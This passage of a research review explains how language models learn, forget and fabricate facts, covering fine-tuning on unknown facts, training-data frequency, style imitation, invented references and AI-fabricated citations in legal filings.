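Zucchet and colleagues tried to teach a finished model about people it didn't know, like Oldquist, by fine-tuning it only on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 people had collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new ones. It did eventually learn about them, but adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the early drop.

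The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the lookup circuit was probably intact. A toy network with a single hidden layer and no attention forgot in much the same way. This suggests that the forgetting occurs in the feed-forward layers, which store associations between names and details. New entries there seem to overwrite old ones. Extra training on people the model had already been trained on was much less harmful. In one test, it raised accuracy on a group of rarely mentioned people from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no comparable collapse elsewhere.

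### Guessing by frequency before using facts

Biographies test whether a model can reproduce a single fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that require two facts, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but France comes up three times as often in the training data of the OLMo-2 family of models. OLMo-2's developers released this data along with many *checkpoints*, or copies of the models saved during training.

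Chan and colleagues first trained their own models, with 163 million parameters, on about a billion tokens of natural text and a varying share of correct comparisons. At each checkpoint they used a regression to find out what best predicted the model's choices. Early on it was frequency, as the models picked the country they had seen more often. Position took over next, with models favouring whichever country came first in the question, or whichever came last. The true areas came to predict the choices only later, and only if there were enough comparisons in the training data:

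| Share of comparisons in the training data | Phases observed |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | frequency, then position, then correct answers |
| 1% | frequency, then correct answers |

The researchers then selected natural text in which every country appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker and correct answers came sooner. This is good but not conclusive evidence that uneven mentions cause the early guessing, because selecting text by country also changes its topics. To check whether the models were just memorizing comparisons, Chan and colleagues withheld a fifth of the country pairs in one run. The true areas came to predict the model's choices about as well on those pairs as on the others.

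In OLMo-2, which trained on natural text alone, the phases mostly came in the same order. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare countries' areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion model after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion models never did. Even Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times in the training data, so a shortage of mentions can't be the reason. Text that mentions it seldom gives its area, and even less often compares that area with another country's. How often a name appears is only a rough guide to how often a particular fact about it is stated or used.

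These results are compatible with the finding that uneven data shorten the plateau, because the tasks differ. In the biographies, frequent people help a model build its lookup circuit, and the model can't infer a person's birthplace from how often that person appears. In the comparisons, the model can use frequency as a shortcut, since larger countries tend to get more mentions.

### Grammar and facts in models trained on natural text

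In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly a language model learns grammar and facts. They retrained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and tested it at 62 checkpoints. On one set of linguistic tests, the model made 97% of its eventual improvement in the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score.

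Newer models also learn grammar early. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo-2 took at most 25 billion training tokens to pass 80% on BLiMP, a test that pairs sentences like "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" with ungrammatical versions, but at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on stories about characters with false beliefs. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) also had OLMo-2 continue openings such as "Alice was" and used another model to grade the grammar. The writing became grammatical abruptly, at about the stage of training when BLiMP scores rose, but scores on school science questions and three reasoning tests did not follow the same pattern.

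The invented biographies isolate facts more cleanly than false-belief stories, which test reasoning about minds, or science questions, which mix knowledge with reasoning. Some aspects of language also come late in training. *CxMP* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 learned to recognize acceptable sentences well before it could interpret the meanings that particular constructions imply.

The scoring method can also change when a model appears to learn something. Guessing on a grammar test with two options scores 50% on average, while a factual test may require the exact word out of tens of thousands. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that an earlier OLMo model had the correct name among its top ten candidates fairly early in training, but took longer to rank it first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested four model families on 91 simple tasks. The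 models learned copying first, then changes of word form such as "run" to "running", and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The order was very similar across models when "learned" meant passing a fixed accuracy, but much less similar when it meant reaching a set share of a model's own best score. The RoBERTa study used the second kind of measure, so its exact percentages deserve less weight than the general order.

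That order may reflect a broader pattern. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that predictions first track how common each word is, and later how common it is after one preceding word, then two, and so on. A model can predict "was born in" from only the last few words, but predicting "Kettering" depends on a name that may be much further back.

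### From small models to large assistants

Invented biographies are useful because their details are unrelated, but in real biographies some details help predict others. The standard runs also document everyone equally well, whereas most real people, like Oldquist, have little written about them. A large model has probably formed its lookup circuit from examples of thousands of famous people long before it is trained on her obituary. The plateau is therefore a poor explanation for the model's failure to recall facts about her. Limited capacity or too few mentions, as in the frequency thresholds of the previous section, are more likely explanations.

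Forgetting may also be milder in large models. Zucchet and colleagues note that earlier work on a larger model found that facts were lost more gradually, but they attribute the difference to having changed the training data more drastically.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that the models never went through post-training. Their training data contained no example of anyone saying "I don't know", so they couldn't learn to abstain when their confidence was low. The experiments show that a model can invent details without being rewarded for it, but they don't measure how much rewards increase this tendency in an assistant, or how much they could reduce it.

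## Fine-tuning experiments that change style or sentence templates

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. Researchers can choose examples that change how the model writes while adding almost no facts, or examples that add facts while keeping the format the same. These experiments are closer to how a real assistant is trained than the experiments with invented biographies are, because they start from large pretrained models and post-training begins with imitating good answers.

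### Copying an assistant's style

In 2023, developers were making cheap chatbots by fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and several reported that the copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made their own copies by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, much of it from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

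The copies picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. This was close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

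Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate ChatGPT lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark about Wikipedia entities, from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. One imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Scoring may account for part of the drop in accuracy, since the benchmark requires an exact match and a chatty answer can miss it. When the researchers trained the model on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the benchmark's style, it scored 27%. That few examples can cover only a small part of the facts the benchmark tests, so most of the gain probably came from better use of facts that LLaMA already had.

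A larger model showed a similar contrast. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro separately on each of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, using 500 to 700 conversations per tone. A second model matched the answers to the right tones 96.3% of the time. When they fine-tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, it answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

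But these two tasks differ in more than style and fact. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone takes about five bits to specify, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone test also used the same format as the training data, whereas the fact test gave exam questions to a model trained on articles. The researchers varied these factors in nearly 4,000 further runs. Question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did, and numbers were harder to learn than categories. Facts about the outside world were about as easy to teach as facts about a character for the model to play. They conclude that teaching a style and teaching a fact are not fundamentally different. This fits the compression argument, because a tone is one small pattern that recurs in every example.

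### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Also in 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a competitive assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 examples. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, post-training would change form and leave factual content nearly untouched.

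In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of support for this idea. Researchers have adapted models with few examples, with changes to few parameters, and with nothing but a well-designed prompt. Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving through long post-training, which is hard to explain if the model is only learning a format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame much of the dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge", and offer a measure instead:

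$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of δ on task T when it can use a model with weights θ. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The tasks tested covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of them. Reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this size by several orders of magnitude.

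However, a short program can still contain facts. Storing a birthplace takes 6.6 bits to pick one of 100 towns and about 20 more to pick out one person in a million, so 151 kilobytes could hold tens of thousands of birthplaces. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position, concluding that superficial changes make up a large part of what post-training adds, but that reasoning and the use of context involve deeper changes.

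### Adding facts in a fixed format

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse case in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by keeping the format constant and varying the share of new facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", collected 170 answers to each using ten different prompts, and labelled the fact Unknown if none was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

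The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, it had learned few of them, and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other facts had dropped. A regression across the runs gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If Unknown facts make up half the set, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more on facts the base model had reliably known. A model trained only on Unknown facts got 95.6% of these right at its early peak but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

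Learning Unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, also led to more errors on kinds of question absent from fine-tuning, such as who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to give answers that aren't based on its existing knowledge, whatever the kind of question. They also tested replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Compared with when it answered everything, its wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but its correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

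One result counts against the simplest version of superficial alignment. Fine-tuning on facts that the base model got right only with some prompts gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. The format was the same in both cases, so the choice of facts must have affected how well the model used its existing knowledge.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a more specific account of ungrounded answers. A model has no stored link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with unfamiliar questions:

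$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here s_i is the target answer for example i, and 𝓛 is the training penalty. P_unf is the best single guess across all unfamiliar examples, and it does not depend on the individual question.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. In a similar test with trivia questions, a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned regardless of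 familiarity, the model's abstentions were also unrelated to familiarity. Fine-tuning can therefore use some internal sign of familiarity, which supports the read-out explanation.

In longer texts, a model can fill gaps in its knowledge with details typical of the genre. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia's plot summaries gave about as much detail for obscure works as for famous ones, but more of the detail about obscure works was false. It described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. A model trained on biographies would presumably give Oldquist a birthplace, a university and a field of study because the biographies it learned from always included them.

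### Overwritten facts and neglected names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts in its training set. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

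They doubt that a habit of guessing explains this fall. In one test they taught a model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets required the model to give answers it had no basis for. Yet a million facts about city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while a million facts about codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the names became less city-like. New facts therefore seem to disturb stored facts about similar names, much as new people displaced old ones in the invented biographies.

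This is strong evidence about how a model loses facts it once knew. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar questions, because the model could originally answer every test question, whereas models often had no stored answer to Kang and colleagues' unfamiliar questions. A model might also learn to guess only about strange codes, and its answers about Milan would not reveal that habit. Both mechanisms could contribute.

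A third possibility is that the model comes to rely less on the name in the question. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and major. When all the questions about one attribute concerned people it had not learned about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had learned about. A few unknown facts did much more harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same type.

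As accuracy fell, the model gave less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, even when their meanings differed. *PRISM* (2026) reports a related finding by Ghosal and colleagues that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can weaken cues specific to the subject, so that a model gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has the relevant knowledge.

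### From short questions to open-ended answers

Most of this work uses short questions with a single answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, looked for the same effect in ordinary assistant training. They split each training answer into separate claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each one consistently. They then trained it on versions of the answers with different shares of known claims, and asked for 500 biographies:

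| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but the model declined to write many of them and gave fewer correct facts in total. The effect was not linear in this test, since the results were almost the same whether half of the claims were known or none. The test covers one model and one dataset, and the version trained on no known claims also gave somewhat shorter answers.

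All three training sets contained 302 refusals among 2,079 examples, yet one model declined to write 214 biographies and another declined only four. A likely reason is that when full answers contain only claims the model knows, a lack of knowledge becomes a reliable cue for refusing. When full answers also contain claims it doesn't know, that cue is useless, as it was for the trivia model whose "I don't know" labels were unrelated to familiarity.

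### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) changed sentence templates, which they define as sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. Any question with that sequence has the same template, whatever its words mean.

The researchers took facts from a Wikipedia-based collection and gave each kind of fact, or *domain*, its own deliberately vague template. In the country template, for example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The model can't tell from this wording that the answer should be a country, so it can learn this only from the template's association with the domain. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such examples and then tested them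 with five versions of each prompt.

The Paris questions in the table are examples of the five versions. The number before each arrow is the accuracy with the domain's own template, and the number after it is the accuracy with another domain's template, such as the genre template applied to a place and its country.

| Version | Paris example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
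| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The models did almost equally well when an antonym reversed the meaning of the prompt, as long as the prompt used its domain's usual template. With another domain's template, accuracy fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in the exact, synonym and antonym versions. Larger models did better on paraphrases in the original domain, but they still depended on templates.

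Accuracy was only 0.13 to 0.24 on the disfluent prompts, which have the right parts of speech in the right order but use random words. The sequence of parts of speech alone is therefore not enough to get the models to produce the fact. The prompt also needs recognisable wording, and an antonym prompt can keep much of the original wording, as "Where is Paris undefined?" does.

The vague wording also makes the drop between domains harder to interpret. If a model has learned to answer a phrase with a genre, and the phrase then appears with a city, nothing in the prompt indicates that the right answer is now a country. Some of the errors may therefore come from ambiguous questions rather than a failure to understand clear ones. The result still shows that changing the template can keep a model from giving a fact that it gives readily in another sentence, as happened with invented people whose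 biographies the model had seen in only one wording.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned. When the models labelled the sentiment of short texts, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonym prompts was 0.85 in domain and 0.48 across domains, and GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on those templates. They also counted a template as in-domain whenever the model answered correctly with it, so some of the gap results from that definition. In addition, the task tested sentiment labelling rather than knowledge of facts about the world.

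### Whether form and facts are stored separately

Gudibande and colleagues changed a model's style without improving its factual accuracy, and Gekhman and colleagues added facts while keeping the format the same. Training can therefore change form and facts separately, but this would be possible even if the same weights stored both. By the compression argument, training would change a style sooner than a set of facts, regardless of where the model stores them.

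Kaplan and colleagues came closer to testing storage by training only some parts of a network. When they updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and scored 95% on training facts it already knew, but it learned just 1% of the new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, this method raised the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred from 39% to 47%, and accuracy on known facts ended 0.9 percentage points below its peak. Full fine-tuning raised the share to 51%, but accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak.

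Updating only the attention layers was enough for the model to learn a new format, but not new facts. When the researchers updated only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94% of the new facts and scored almost 100% on the known ones, so it must have learned the format as well. These results show a difference in what each part can easily learn, but they don't establish where a pretrained model stores grammar or facts such as birthplaces.

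A model can still store a fact that it gets wrong after fine-tuning. When Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts near the end of training, the model's attention to names recovered, along with much of its accuracy on facts that were not in the added examples. Those facts must have remained in the weights while the model was getting them wrong.

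## How often an entity appears in training and how often models get it wrong

For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to estimate how often each entity appeared in the training data, and some estimates are much better than others.

### Ways of counting mentions

The simplest way to count how often an entity appears in training data is to search for its name. But "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or the Buffalo Bills football team, and an article about the Bills may mostly call them "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) instead linked each mention in the English Wikipedia to the entity it refers to, using hyperlinks, a program that identifies names from their context, and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. Even when they retrieved many passages per entity, a language model judged over 97% of the passages to be about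 the right one. The figure fell to 84% for exact searches for an entity's main name, and to 27% for searches that ignored capital letters and included nicknames.

Most developers don't release their training data, so many studies use a substitute, such as an entity's Wikipedia page views or the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with the number of times each entity was mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models. From a random sample of people, places, organisations, artworks and products, they took the 1,000 entities with the most mentions and the 1,000 with the fewest, in equal numbers of each type. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical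 and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.76 for all entities but 0.10 for the rare ones, and for rare people it was almost exactly zero.

Page views can therefore distinguish Einstein from Oldquist, but they can't rank Oldquist among other minor academics. Leaving out entities of medium frequency probably raised the overall correlation, and the rare entities may have been too close in frequency to rank reliably. The counts also came from name searches, although the researchers first used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous names.

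### Accuracy on common and rare facts

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that models were more accurate on questions with more relevant documents. The same year, Mallen and colleagues created the PopQA question set and found that accuracy also rose with the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject of the question.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the relationship more precisely by training models with up to a billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia. The models answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training data. OLMo-2's 1-billion-parameter model, which trained on more than 100 times as much text, scored 13.9% overall and 74% on the frequent pairs, and most of the overall difference came from rare facts.

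The best predictor of accuracy was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer (Oldquist and Kettering, for example). It predicted accuracy better than page views or separate counts of either name. Increasing the models' size from 170 million to a billion parameters improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but made little difference to rarer ones. This is consistent with the frequency thresholds that Pan and colleagues found with invented people.

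The researchers also tested the billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had gained or lost. It learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but also forgot them more often. It learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in one to ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000. Some of this forgetting is unsurprising, because a model can only forget facts it has learned.

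The wording of the passages may matter too. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right came from passages that more often named both entities instead of using phrases like "the 47th president" or "he". This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not test it by rewriting the passages. Overall, accuracy rises with frequency, as the learning explanation predicts, but frequency does not determine whether a model knows a particular fact.

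### Open-ended descriptions

PopQA tests only facts that its designers chose to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead asked 20 models to list every fact they could about each of 500 subjects, drawn at random from Wikipedia articles that passed some quality filters. They told the models to return an empty list for unfamiliar subjects. Another model compared each list with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. *Precision* is the share of a model's statements that these sources supported, and *recall* is the share of the facts in the sources that the model listed.

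| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.5% | 24.6% |

Across all 20 models, the sources contradicted 7% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 44%. Some of that 44% were probably true, so low precision does not mean that most of the unsupported statements were false. The contradicted statements were often about dates and places of birth. For example, one model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, but Wikipedia gives 1970. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 gave an architect and a county for a historic house, as an entry on one should, but the reference contradicted both.

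In an earlier run with a different judge, Giordano and Razniewski tested three models on 200 subjects in each of three popularity groups:

| Model | Measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| | Recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| | Recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
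| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| | Recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

DeepSeek's precision and recall both improved as popularity rose. GPT-5.4's recall rose only for the most popular subjects, while its precision fell steadily. Lower precision doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 has learned less about famous subjects, because the prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 for obscure ones. If a model makes 80 claims about Einstein and 50 are correct, its precision is 63%. If it makes five claims about Oldquist and four are correct, its precision is 80%, even though it made far more correct claims about Einstein.

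The sources may also have made precision look worse for famous subjects. In a separate check, 20 web pages contained only 41% of the information found in 200 pages, so they could easily omit a true but minor detail about a famous person.

The researchers also tested the same three models on 100 subjects that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "National Archive of Future Events". The correct response was always an empty list. GPT-5.4 generated 213 claims about 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek generated 1,944 about 43 (roughly 45 per subject), and Llama 4 Scout generated 617 about 91.

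None of these subjects could have had a real history in the training data, so entity frequency poorly explains such large differences between models. Some errors may have occurred because the names resembled real ones, but all the models were given the same list, so they must also differ in how readily they describe something unfamiliar.

### Fabricated references

References have a strict form, and readers can check every detail. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models had to use JSON, a data format with a labelled field for each detail. Of the roughly 332,000 references the researchers could extract, 50.3% had titles that matched no paper they could find. They checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed the result for 392.

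| Model | Responses in the required format | References with no matching paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.7% | 14.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 62.9% | 94.9% |

Grok and DeepSeek formatted references almost equally well, but Grok invented more than five times as large a share of its references. These rates depend heavily on the task. Each prompt required 10, 20 or 30 references in one field, which left little room for a model to give only those it knew. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study by Walters and Wilder, which checked 636 references in short literature reviews and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. GPT-5's rate of 51% comes from a different task, so it isn't evidence that newer models are worse.

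Some of Xu and colleagues' results suggest that frequency matters. When they repeated the prompts, real references recurred more consistently than invented ones, and the most common real references were to famous papers such as "U-Net". The share of invented references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate citations, but some were also published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen them in training.

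Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked at citation counts directly. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct, while 68 referred to real papers but had errors in the details, and 17 referred to papers that don't exist. Xu and colleagues checked only titles, so their method would have counted most of those 68 as valid.

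For the real papers, Niimi measured how similar the model's reference was to the correct one and fitted this line, where c is the number of times others have cited the paper:

$$\text{similarity} = 0.129 + 0.088 \ln c$$

The predicted similarity is 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Citation count explained 56% of the variation. But a well-formed reference can score high even when many of its details are false. One scored 0.80 despite having invented co-authors, the wrong publication venue, and invented volume and page numbers.

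Accuracy also varied across the fields of a reference. GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but it almost never got co-authors or journals right until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Accuracy on the year was almost unrelated to citation count, perhaps because the model guessed the year from when the topic was popular. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a similar ranking across earlier studies, with titles the most accurate field and DOIs, the codes that identify individual articles, the least. Titles rank high partly because researchers usually decide whether a reference is real by looking for its title, so references with badly wrong titles count as inventions and are left out of the comparison.

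These results help explain why models fabricate references even though most articles appear more than once in the training data, a question Kalai and Vempala left open. Niimi points out that blog posts and discussions often mention a paper's title and first author, but its volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. A model may therefore have trained on hundreds of mentions of a paper but very few that include its page numbers.

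How often a paper appears in training does not fully explain why models cite papers that don't exist, since a model could name a well-known paper instead. Some of these references seem to combine real parts. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 produced a reference with real researchers' names, the opening of a real title and a real journal. The rest of the title and the numbers were made up.

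Lawyers have submitted similar fabrications to courts. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was only alleged. In one early case, against the airline Avianca, lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions, complete with quotations and internal citations. When the court challenged them, Charlotin notes, they submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

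*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The counts also depend on how many lawyers use AI, how carefully they check its output and what courts notice, so they are not error rates.

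### Frequent associations that displace the right answer

Frequency can also cause errors about facts that a model knows. To illustrate this, Hu and colleagues describe a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory of special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Text about special relativity mentions Einstein so often that a model may choose him despite the word "not". Their theory compares the probabilities of the two answers:

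$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \cdot \frac{q_s}{q_*}$$

Here π_s is the training frequency of the misleading association, and π_* is that of the association leading to the right answer. q_s and q_* are the probabilities that each association produces its answer once the model is following it. If q_s and q_* are equal and the misleading association is five times as common, the wrong answer is about five times as likely as the right one. But the derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the candidates' relative plausibility, so it describes what happens if a model ignores the decisive detail but doesn't prove that a model will ignore it.

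In the experiment with pairs of similar scientists, giving the models both scientists' profiles reduced the highest error rate from 37.2% to 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. The main difficulty was therefore recalling and applying the decisive fact, not comparing two descriptions.

All eight configurations made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a general preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors either. With little reasoning, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 17.4% of the time in these cases and 34.2% of the time in the others. This may be because the decisive detail was a fact about the wrong scientist, and models learn more facts about famous people. Any misleading association must be more specific than fame, such as a link between a person and an award. Hu and colleagues could not count these associations because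 the training data were not available.

Gottesman and colleagues could count how often a subject and an answer appeared together in training. They gave their billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and recorded whether it continued with "Rome". The model repeated the new answer most often when the subject and the original answer had rarely appeared together. After about one pass through the training data, it had become resistant to changing its most frequent associations. The frequent answer was the true one here, so resisting the prompt was not a factual error. But the test shows that a frequent association can override what a prompt states, which is how Hu and colleagues think the shortcut errors arise.

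Items that appear often in training can also interfere with one another. Niimi's model returned a reference to a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which it attributed to Ian Goodfellow and others. Goodfellow is the lead author of two very highly cited papers with almost identical titles, and other researchers have written surveys with similar wording. The closest real paper had 19,612 citations, far more than the roughly 1,200 at which Niimi estimates that memorization becomes nearly exact, so that threshold is at most a rough guide.

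### Other differences between common and rare subjects

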